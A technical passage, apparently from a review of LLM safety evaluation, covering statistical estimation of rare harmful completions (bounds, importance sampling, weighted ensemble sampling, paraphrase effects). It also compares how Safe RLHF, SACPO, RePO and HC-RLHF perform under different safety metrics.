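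These bounds apply to one prompt chosen in advance. If a model had a 3% chance of harm on each of 100 prompts, about five of those prompts would produce 100 safe completions by chance. An evaluator who selected those prompts and reported the 2.95% bound for each would be wrong every time. For the bounds on 313 prompts to all hold with 95% confidence, a simple correction divides the 5% error rate by 313, which raises the bound after 100 safe completions to 8.4%.

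A positive result also leaves a wide range of possible values for $p(x)$. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their any-of-100 rate does not estimate the chance of harm per response. If an evaluator knows only that a prompt failed at least once in 100 tries, $p(x)$ could be as low as 0.05% or as high as 100%. Publishing the number of unsafe completions for each prompt, instead of just a yes or no, narrows this range without further sampling.

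Results on similar prompts can be more informative than the upper bound, because they show what usually happens rather than the worst case for one prompt. After five safe completions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 45%. At that rate, harm in the next 150 completions would be almost certain. But in Broadwater and Broadwater's tests, Qwen gave five safe completions on each of 4,923 prompts, and only 790 of those prompts (16.0%) produced an unsafe completion in a separate run of 150. For Gemma, it was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%).

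### Choosing which prompts to sample again

If 16% of the apparently clean prompts can still produce failures, it would help to know which ones. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the verdicts from the first five completions to predict failure from a prompt's text. It uses features such as length, readability and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. They scored each prompt with a classifier trained on prompts with other intents, so that it could not simply recognize a near-copy. They then ranked the clean prompts by score and looked up their results in the 150-sample run.

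The top tenth of the ranking for Qwen contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%, where a random tenth would contain about 10%. For Gemma it contained 40 of 214, or 18.7%. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well. It found 190 of Qwen's hidden failures and 36 of Gemma's. Prompt length was a poor guide, since choosing the longest prompts first did worse than chance for Qwen and better than chance for Gemma.

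The automated judge agreed with a human reader on 80% of 200 responses. If it had randomly flagged one in about 3,900 safe completions, those false flags alone could have produced all of Gemma's 214 hidden failures. But the hidden failures cluster on prompts that resemble known failures, and random flags would not, so at least some of them must have another cause. The judge could still be that cause if it repeatedly misreads answers on certain topics.

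Ten per cent is a low baseline. Giving 150 more completions to each of 493 Qwen prompts takes 73,950 completions, enough to give 15 more to each of the 4,923 clean prompts instead. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test spreading the completions evenly. Which plan finds more failing prompts depends on how rare the hidden harm is. In the table below, the concentrated plan gives 150 completions to each prompt in the top tenth, which is assumed to contain 25.4% of the failing prompts whatever their harm probability.

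| Harm probability on a failing prompt | Found with 15 completions on every prompt | Found with 150 completions on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 25% |
| 1% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

A sensible plan would therefore spread a moderate number of completions over all prompts first, and concentrate them on fewer prompts only when looking for the rarest failures. Even then, about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's lay outside the top tenth. The researchers warn that a low score does not show that a prompt is safe.

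The method has also had little testing elsewhere. On StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Angell and colleagues used, Qwen without a safety instruction had 21 hidden failures among 277 clean prompts. The top tenth of the ranking contained three of them, while a random tenth would contain about two.

Sampling some prompts more than others can distort the estimates. Suppose a prompt has a true harm probability of 1%, and the evaluator draws 150 more completions only if the first five are safe. Dividing the prompt's unsafe completions by its total completions then gives 1.9% on average, nearly twice the true value. If any of the first five completions is unsafe, the estimate stays at 20% or higher because the evaluator draws no more. The evaluator can avoid this distortion by using only the first five completions for every prompt to calculate the aggregate rate, and only the later completions to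 estimate the harm probability of each prompt that received them.

### Importance sampling

Choosing prompts well does nothing to make harm more frequent on a particular prompt. Importance sampling does this by drawing completions from an altered model that produces harm more often. It then corrects for the alteration by giving each completion a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If $q$ is the altered model and $h(x,y)$ is 1 for an unsafe completion and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is

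$$\widehat{p}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x)$$

The correction works because the altered model's probability cancels. The altered model samples a completion $y$ with probability $q(y\mid x)$, and each sample is weighted by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$, so $y$ contributes $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on average, which is its probability under the original model.

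Suppose the original model produces an unsafe completion on a prompt once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so once in five. If the weights of all unsafe completions are equal, each is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A sample of 500 from the altered model will contain about 100 unsafe completions, whose weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate, with a typical error of about 9%. A sample of 500 from the original model would contain no unsafe completions 95% of the time.

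Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched their direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. For each target model, they used a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests to choose one altered model, then applied it to all the requests. The reduction in samples does not account for the computing time needed to calculate each sample's probability under both models and to search for a good altered model.

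They also tried the method on flattery and made-up facts, two kinds of misbehaviour that refusals don't cover. For both, they used 20 harmless but leading questions and two of the models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

Their direct estimates are also uncertain because they came from 10,000 completions. Ten unsafe completions in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. The researchers left out requests with no unsafe completions in 10,000 because there was nothing to compare with. The comparison therefore supports the method down to probabilities of roughly one in 10,000. It provides little evidence for some of the paper's smaller figures, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one question. Checking that number directly would take hundreds of billions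 of completions.

### When the weights go wrong

The estimate is unbiased only if the altered model can produce every harmful completion that the original model can. In practice, the altered model also has to produce them often enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call the failure to do so under-coverage.

Suppose the harm on the same prompt, which has a probability of 0.01%, comes equally from two kinds of answer. The altered model gives the first kind often but the second only once in 100,000 completions, so an answer of the second kind has a weight of 5. A sample of 500 will contain no answer of the second kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be near 0.005%, half the true value. In the remaining 0.5% of samples, a single such answer will push the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true value. The average over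 all samples is right, but almost every estimate is too low, and the sample contains no sign of the error.

Long completions make the problem worse, because the weight is a product with one factor for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 7. At 5% per token, the factor is about 17,000. An altered model that does harm very often can therefore still be a poor choice if it has moved too far from the original. Angell and colleagues chose their altered model to keep the weights stable, and found that it gave smaller errors than the alternatives they tried.

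Yang and colleagues add that Angell and colleagues' method, unlike their own, needs some harmful completions to start from, and these may be hard to get when harm is very rare. They tested their method on more than 300 rare events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events, in which particular tokens appear in the text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, after accounting for training.

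Even with such gains, the estimates can still be imprecise. For events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but far too coarse to rank two training methods whose harm probabilities differ by a factor of two.

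In any use of importance sampling, the weights must use the original model's probabilities under the settings being tested, including temperature and any truncation. Otherwise, the estimate will be for a different system. Because $h$ is a judge's verdict, the method estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's completions, including false flags.

Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's weights, which are available to the developer and to anyone testing an open model. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial service must rely on direct sampling and the bounds above.

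### Moving samples during generation

An evaluator can also make harmful completions more frequent without altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physical simulation. The method pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished completions by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

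Suppose 100 unfinished answers each start with a weight of 0.01. After the first stretch of text, 98 look like refusals and two look like the start of compliance. The algorithm redraws 50 from each group. The 50 refusals share a weight of 0.98, or 0.0196 each, and the 50 copies of the two risky openings share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of those copies end in harm and no other answers do, the estimated harm probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would have continued each risky opening only once. If a tenth of such continuations are harmful, it would have found no harm 81% of the time.

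The researchers prove that the estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, and poor grouping only makes it less precise. This is safer than relying on an altered model to cover every kind of harm, but the result will still miss any kind of opening that doesn't appear among the first 100. The 50 risky answers in the example also come from only two openings, so they carry less information than 50 independent answers would. Repeating the whole procedure several times shows how much the estimate varies.

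Because every token comes from the original model, an evaluator can apply a new definition of harm to the same finished answers and get another unbiased estimate. An altered model tuned to one kind of harm may sample another kind poorly. Liu, Didier and colleagues recommend a version that groups unfinished answers by the model's internal activity, so it also requires more access than a commercial service normally gives.

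### Other wordings of the same request

Even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ applies only to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request, without asking it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. Importance sampling made it practical to estimate a harm probability for each paraphrase.

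Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. On a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of harm rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 1.4 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from zero to 0.14. The lowest estimates are too small to confirm by direct sampling, and the highest of 25 estimates will tend to be an overestimate.

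A second test avoids both problems. For each request in a subset of 100, the researchers drew 100 fresh completions with the original wording and 100 with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful completion.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
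| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the wording raised the any-of-100 rate more than fivefold. Most users would see a smaller effect, because they don't know in advance which of 25 wordings works best. Still, 100 safe completions to one wording are weak evidence of how the model handles the request in other wordings. An evaluator who can sample a fixed number of completions and wants to know whether a model will ever help with a request should probably spread them over several wordings. An evaluator who wants $p(x)$ for an exact prompt, perhaps because an application sends that prompt automatically, should use them all on that prompt.

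### Forecasting the worst prompt

Angell and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ untested prompts a model receives in use has a harm probability above a threshold $\delta$. They use the formula given earlier, $1-(1-S(\delta))^n$, and estimate $S(\delta)$, the share of prompts above the threshold, from tested prompts. To check the method, they used a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases as the tested prompts and the other 70% as future prompts. The forecasts closely matched the results on the future prompts at several thresholds.

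That test was fairly easy because each request had 25 paraphrases, split at random, so almost every request had some wordings in both groups. The forecast was tested almost entirely on new wordings of familiar requests, but a real deployment will also bring new requests. Keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same group would show how well the method works on new requests.

The forecast is also uncertain when few tested prompts exceed the threshold. If one of the about 2,300 test prompts is above $\delta$, the estimated chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will be above it is 35%. This forecast uses one in 2,300 as the estimate of $S(\delta)$, and the 95% interval around that estimate gives forecasts from 1% to 91%. The true uncertainty is larger because paraphrases of the same request tend to fail together.

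When $\delta$ is above the highest harm probability in the test set, the estimated $S(\delta)$ is zero, so the formula forecasts no risk for any number of new prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can produce estimates beyond this point by fitting a curve to the top of the distribution and extending it. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts, but repeated sampling took too much computation, so they replaced $p(x)$ with the probability of particular hand-written harmful answers. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could replace these probabilities. The extended curve would still depend on the assumption that the worst unseen prompts resemble the worst tested ones, and a jailbreak that works in a new way would violate that assumption.

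## How Safe RLHF, SACPO and RePO compare under different metrics

In one of the most direct tests of a per-prompt safety constraint, Peng and colleagues compared their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which limit average cost. They used only one completion per prompt, although most per-prompt metrics need several. RePO was the safest by nearly every measure they reported, but the size of its lead depended on the measure. The order of Safe RLHF and SACPO changed with the judge and the prompts.

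### How each method trains

Safe RLHF combines reward and cost into a single score and adjusts the weight on cost during training. Dai and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ is the expected cost plus the safety margin $d$. Training alternates between adjusting $\lambda$ and updating the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each step. The multiplier works like an exchange rate. At $\lambda=1$, an answer that gains 4 points of reward for 3 extra points of cost is worth giving, and at $\lambda=2$ it is not.

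Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more and 0.5 or less improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 compared the answers.

SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization) trains for one objective and then for the other. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, can use direct preference optimization (DPO) for both steps. DPO adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it needs no separate reward model. Training in steps works because of the form of the ideal solution. Suppose the aim is to maximize $R-\lambda C$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a fixed $\lambda$,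 the best model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\right]e^{-C(x,y)/(\beta/\lambda)}$$

The part in brackets is the best model for helpfulness alone, up to a constant for each prompt. Multiplying by the last factor has the same effect as training that model further for low cost, with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ on drift from it. The factors can be multiplied in either order, so a developer can also train for safety first.

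A larger $\lambda$ weakens the drift penalty in the safety step, so the model can move further. Peng and colleagues list $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta/\lambda=0.025$, so $\lambda=4$. The developer picks this value in advance, and neither step corrects it if the average cost ends up above the limit.

RePO uses PPO, as Safe RLHF does, but first sorts each batch of completions into safe and unsafe ones with the cost model. If $\ell_R$ and $\ell_C$ are the PPO objectives for reward and cost, training maximizes

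$$\ell_R\ \text{ on safe completions},\qquad \frac{\ell_R-\lambda\,\ell_C}{1+\lambda}\ \text{ on unsafe ones}$$

A safe completion earns credit only for helpfulness, so making a refusal more emphatic gains nothing. After each batch $\mathcal{B}$, the penalty weight grows in proportion to the batch's mean rectified cost:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \min\left\{\lambda+\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}}\max(C(x,y),0),\ \lambda_{\max}\right\}$$

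Rectified costs are never negative, so $\lambda$ never decreases. Safe RLHF's multiplier can decrease because the average cost can fall below its limit, whereas the mean rectified cost can't fall below its limit of zero. Peng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and kept $\lambda$ between 1 and 15. On an unsafe completion, cost has 50% of the weight relative to reward when $\lambda$ is 1 and 94% when it is 15.

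Peng and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with an unlimited penalty on rectified cost is equivalent to the strict constraint, because the penalty for any violation would eventually outweigh any reward. They capped $\lambda$ to keep it from growing too fast. With $\lambda$ at 15, a completion with a cost of +0.1 loses 1.5 points, so a gain of 2 points in reward would more than offset the penalty. Even perfect training on the capped objective could therefore leave some mildly unsafe answers.

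RePO is harsher in practice than that calculation suggests. PPO compares each completion's cost with the cost predicted by another model, the critic. A completion can have a lower cost than predicted and still be unsafe, so RePO sorts completions by their actual cost instead of rectifying the difference. If the critic predicts −10 and a completion scores +1, the difference is about 11, although the rectified cost is only 1. RePO can therefore push hard against even a mild failure on a prompt that the model usually answers safely.

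### Design and results

Peng and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and from Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. For Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, they used Beaver-v1, the model Dai and colleagues released after the first of their three rounds. For SACPO, they also refer to a released model, although an appendix lists settings for training one from Alpaca-7B. On Llama3.2-3B, they trained models with all three methods themselves.

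Each trained model gave one response per test prompt. The cost model from Dai and colleagues' first round scored responses to the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts. GPT-4o then scored responses to about 518 prompts, 100 from that test set and the rest from four other collections. It used a scale from 0 to 10, and the instructions were to give safe responses more than 5.

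The figures below come from the February 2025 revision of Peng and colleagues' preprint. Peng and colleagues again report in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that RePO outperforms strong baselines, but they give no numbers there, so anyone who needs exact values should check the conference paper. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Model | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Safety rate, cost model | Safety rate, GPT-4o |
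|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | +4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

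### From mean cost to safety rate

Mean cost and the cost model's safety rate both rank RePO first, Safe RLHF second and SACPO last on both starting models, but the relative size of the gaps depends on the metric. On Alpaca-7B, RePO's mean cost is 1.35 points below Safe RLHF's, about a third of the 4.18-point gap between Safe RLHF and SACPO. RePO's safety rate is 5.5 points above Safe RLHF's, more than half of the 9.9-point gap between Safe RLHF and SACPO. The unsafe shares are 3.9% for RePO, 9.4% for Safe RLHF and 19.3% for SACPO. As a ratio of unsafe completions, the gap between RePO and Safe RLHF is the larger one, since Safe RLHF produces 2.4 times as many as RePO and SACPO produces about twice as many as Safe RLHF.

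The two metrics rank all eight rows of the table in the same order, except for one pair. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B has a slightly lower mean cost than RePO on Llama3.2-3B (−12.50 against −12.43), but RePO has the higher safety rate (91.46% against 90.58%). Both differences are tiny and the starting models differ, so this pair is not evidence that either method is better. Choosing by mean cost can select the wrong model, as in the earlier examples, but that did not happen here between methods applied to the same starting model.

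Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B clearly shows that an average limit can permit a great deal of harm. Its mean cost of −6.92 is well below zero, yet 23% of its completions are unsafe. SACPO's mean cost on the same model is +4.12, which fails even the average limit, so safety compensation can't explain why 46% of its completions are unsafe. The penalty on cost was too weak for this model, an explanation consistent with SACPO's large gain in reward.

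The mean costs give little evidence that RePO's safe answers have less extreme costs than Safe RLHF's, though one might expect this because RePO gives no credit for extra safety. If unsafe completions from the Alpaca-7B versions of both methods had a mean cost of +10, safe completions would average −14.8 for both, and the whole difference in mean cost would come from the number of unsafe completions. If unsafe completions averaged +5 instead, safe ones would average −14.6 for RePO and −14.3 for Safe RLHF. RePO's higher reward is better evidence that its answers are less restrictive.

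### Changing the judge and the prompts

GPT-4o also rated RePO safest overall, but on Alpaca-7B it rated SACPO safer than Safe RLHF (59.50% to 51.16%), reversing the cost model's order. The two evaluations used different judges and mostly different prompts. The breakdown by prompt set helps separate the effects of these changes.

| Prompts | Number | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
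| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |

On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o and the cost model both rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO. The gap was 12 points with GPT-4o and 9.9 points with the cost model on the full test set. Changing the judge did not reverse the order on this dataset, so the reversal comes from the other prompts.

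The hateful-speech prompts account for 37 of the roughly 43 prompts that make up SACPO's overall lead. Without them, SACPO would lead by less than 2 points. If the evaluation had used 178 additional malicious instructions in their place, Safe RLHF would probably have come out ahead.

The choice of judge may still affect the results on the new prompts. Peng and colleagues did not run the cost model on them, so it might have favored Safe RLHF there as well. Applying both judges to all of the responses would settle this with little extra work.

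The original cost-model scores may also have been biased against SACPO. Safe RLHF and RePO both trained against the cost model that later scored the test, so they could learn to exploit its mistakes. SACPO's DPO steps train on preference pairs and don't use the cost model. This difference can't explain RePO's lead over Safe RLHF, since both trained against the cost model. Peng and colleagues take the GPT-4o results as evidence that RePO did not merely overfit. The results on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts support this, since RePO leads Safe RLHF there by 13 points under GPT-4o, more than twice its lead under the cost model.

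RePO's safety score depends heavily on the prompts. The cost model rated 96% of its responses safe. GPT-4o rated 94% safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts but only 49% on the physical-safety prompts, which ask the model to justify bad advice, such as tasting a colourful mushroom found in the woods. Applying a training penalty to every prompt in the training set does not guarantee safe responses to other prompts.

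### Results for individual prompts

Peng and colleagues claim that RePO improves safety "across nearly all prompts". With one response per prompt, their safety rates cannot establish this.

Under the earlier bounds, if RePO's true aggregate harmful rate is 3.92%, its any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to 33.0%. If Safe RLHF's true rate is 9.42%, its any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 9.4% to 62.8%. Safe RLHF could therefore have the lower any-of-k rate from $k=3$ onwards if its harm were concentrated on a few prompts and RePO's were thinly spread. The data neither suggest nor exclude this. Worst-of-k cost can't be derived from the results either.

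The paper illustrates safety compensation with two answers from Beaver-v1. When asked for good reasons to kill a person, the model declined and said that killing is never the answer. When asked why a prank video in which someone takes a police officer's gun would attract YouTube views, it listed several reasons and gave no warning. The answers are an example of uneven safety, but they can't show that the very safe answer allowed the unsafe one, because a model trained without any average constraint could give the same two answers.

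GPT-4o's direct comparisons come closer to a per-prompt test because they pair two models' responses to the same prompt. GPT-4o compared each trained model with its starting model, scoring harmlessness, helpfulness and detail together, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness.

| Starting model and method | Trained model preferred | Starting model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 50.78% | 8.72% |
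| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | 63.17% | 18.22% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 67.64% | 7.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 43.99% | 23.06% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 40.70% | 30.81% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | 65.31% | 9.50% |

RePO improved about two thirds of the responses, which is a strong result. Some of the ties may be prompts on which the starting model was already safe. The right-hand column, which shows the share of responses that got worse, is more direct evidence of whether training sacrifices some prompts for others. On Alpaca-7B, RePO and Safe RLHF differ by only about four prompts in that column, so the per-prompt constraint did little to reduce the number of responses that got worse. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO did much better, with 9.5% of responses getting worse against 23.1% for Safe RLHF. Neither column isolates safety, since GPT-4o may have preferred the starting model's answer because it was more helpful.

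Pairwise preferences and safety rates can also rank models differently. On the 40 controversial prompts, GPT-4o preferred the Alpaca-based RePO model's response on 42.5% and SACPO's on 22.5%, yet it rated more of SACPO's responses safe. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the Llama versions of RePO and Safe RLHF each won 42 comparisons, but GPT-4o rated 86% of RePO's responses safe and 73% of Safe RLHF's. A win rate counts which answer is preferred even when both are safe or both are unsafe, so it should not be used as a measure of harm.

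### How much the rectifier explains

Peng and colleagues argue that their comparison with Safe RLHF also serves as an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. Both methods use PPO with the same reward and cost models, and their designs differ mainly in the rectifier.

Their training logs support the argument. The researchers ran Safe RLHF's algorithm and RePO five times each with different random seeds and counted the unsafe completions in each batch of 128 samples. Under Safe RLHF's algorithm, the count rose again while the average cost was below the limit, whereas under RePO it kept falling until training converged. When half of all completions are unsafe, chance alone moves the count in one batch by about six, or by two to three after averaging five runs, so a sustained trend is stronger evidence than a difference between two batches.

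These runs match the two methods more closely than the Alpaca-7B results do. They also start with an average cost already below the limit, which suits RePO best, and they measure harm with the cost model used for training. They are good evidence for the mechanism but don't show how large the benefit would be over a well-tuned Safe RLHF.

The comparison on Llama3.2-3B is also fairly well matched, since Peng and colleagues trained every method from the same model. RePO's safety rate under the cost model is 14.7 points higher than Safe RLHF's there, a larger gap than on Alpaca-7B. The Alpaca-7B comparison is less well matched because Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1 with their own mix of prompts and settings, and added a loss on ordinary instruction data that does not appear in RePO's published algorithm. Any of these differences could affect safety or helpfulness.

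Even a perfectly matched comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF would test more than one change. RePO restricts the cost penalty to unsafe completions, but it also uses a penalty multiplier, $\lambda$, that can only grow, while Safe RLHF's can also fall. The growing multiplier alone might explain much of any difference in results. On the test set, Alpaca-7B's mean cost is 6.24 before training, and the mean rectified cost can't be lower than the mean cost. If the training prompts are similar, $\lambda$ rises by at least 0.62 per update at the start. If the model didn't improve, $\lambda$ would go from 1 to its cap of 15 within 23 updates. The model does improve, which slows the rise, but RePO may still spend much of its training with a far heavier penalty than Safe RLHF would apply once its average limit was met.

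Safe RLHF with a heavier penalty might therefore close part of the gap. Tightening its limit slightly would probably not help, because Beaver-v1, trained with a limit of zero, reached a mean cost of −12.50 on these test prompts, already well below the limit of −3 used in later rounds. To make the penalty heavier, a developer would need to set the limit below the model's current mean cost or keep the multiplier above some minimum. Peng and colleagues report only one version of Safe RLHF for each starting model.

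There are two reasons to doubt that a heavier penalty in Safe RLHF would close the whole gap. First, Dai and colleagues found that large fixed weights over-optimized harmlessness and reduced helpfulness. Those weights applied to safe and unsafe completions alike, whereas RePO's split avoids penalizing completions that are already safe. Second, RePO achieved a higher average reward than Safe RLHF, by 1.72 points on Alpaca-7B and 1.36 on Llama3.2-3B. A heavier penalty would probably lower Safe RLHF's reward further, so the two methods would still differ when matched on helpfulness.

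A useful ablation would train two variants. The first would be Safe RLHF with a multiplier that never falls and no batch split, and the second would be RePO with a fixed penalty weight and the split kept. If the first variant produced most of the improvement, persistence of the penalty would matter more than rectification. Each variant would need several training runs, because the published table gives one value per method and no range across seeds.

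### Later comparisons

No independent replication of RePO seems to have appeared, but other researchers have compared their methods with SACPO. Their results suggest that how SACPO ranks depends on both the metric and the version of SACPO.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested its own method and SACPO on 1,172 prompts. SACPO gave 922 safe responses and the new method gave 919. The paper also reports that SACPO accumulated 20.4% more "regret", a measure that combines helpfulness scores with a safety penalty, where lower is better. The penalty weight is 20, the same value the paper used to train its own method. A model tends to do well on the objective it was trained for, so the difference in regret is weaker evidence than it appears. An evaluator who accepts the paper's weighting of safety against helpfulness would choose the new method, even though the two methods are effectively tied on the number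 of unsafe answers.

Du and colleagues report that their method, which also builds on DPO, outperforms SACPO but only matches P-SACPO. P-SACPO is a variant from Wachi and colleagues that balances reward and safety by linearly merging the parameters of trained models. Peng and colleagues compared RePO with basic SACPO, so their table may understate what stepwise alignment can achieve, especially for Llama3.2-3B, where reward and safety were clearly out of balance.

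Peng et al. have released their code for RePO and Dai et al. theirs for Safe RLHF, and Beaver-v1 is publicly available. Another group could therefore retrain RePO, draw many responses per prompt from it and from Beaver-v1, and test whether RePO leads in the any-of-k rate as it does in the safety rate.

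## Methods that constrain confidence, tails or the whole cost distribution

RePO strengthens Safe RLHF by penalizing unsafe completions individually, and other methods do so differently. HC-RLHF tests statistically whether the average cost meets its limit. CS-RLHF applies a fixed penalty whenever the average exceeds the limit. RAD compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, and CVaR training targets the worst completions to each prompt. These constraints allow more harm than the methods' names suggest. For instance, a model can pass HC-RLHF's test while nearly half of its completions are unsafe.

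### High confidence about an average

The average cost on a sample of prompts can fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this by splitting the prompts into two sets. They train a model on the first set under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their mean:

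$$\widehat{\mathbb{E}}[C]+K\,\widehat{\mathrm{SD}}[C]\le\tau$$

They then sample the model on the $m$ prompts in the second set and compute an upper confidence bound on its mean cost:

$$\bar{C}+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs, $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. HC-RLHF returns the model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "no solution found". The published pseudocode compares raw costs with zero at this step, so anyone using a limit below zero has to subtract it from the costs first.

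HC-RLHF provably returns a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test set, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The guarantee is still about the expected cost, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes HC-RLHF as replacing the expectation constraint with a probabilistic guarantee. With $\delta=0.1$, there is at most a 10% chance that the procedure returns a model whose mean cost is too high, but the share of unsafe completions could be anything from zero to well over 10%.

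Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 8 and the test set contains 4,000 prompts. The bound is only 0.16 above the measured mean, so a model with a measured mean of −0.2 passes at a limit of zero. If its costs are normally distributed around that mean, 49% of its completions are unsafe. A larger test set would narrow the margin, so a model could pass with a mean even closer to the limit.

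The 10% also refers to all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. If training always produced a model slightly over the limit, nearly 10% of runs would pass the test by luck, and every model returned would break the constraint.

The standard deviation in the training constraint only mildly discourages spread. With the researchers' coefficients, 4,000 test prompts and batches of 64 completions, $K$ would be about 0.69. Methods A and B from the section on graded scores would then score −6.5 and −5.9, so A would still look safer despite its far higher unsafe share. B would look safer only if $K$ were above 0.8.

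Another weakness of HC-RLHF is that its cost model has no fixed zero point. Chittepu and colleagues trained the model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set zero. A cost limit of zero and the share of responses with costs below zero therefore have no fixed meaning.

The researchers tested the guarantee in 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, using 1,000 resampled prompts each time. HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. If it failed at the permitted rate of 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the researchers never saw the test reject a bad model.

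The second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with one model trained per method at each of five limits on mean cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The paper labels those two Safe RLHF models unsafe, but a model with a mean cost of −8.5 would also get that label at a limit of −9.

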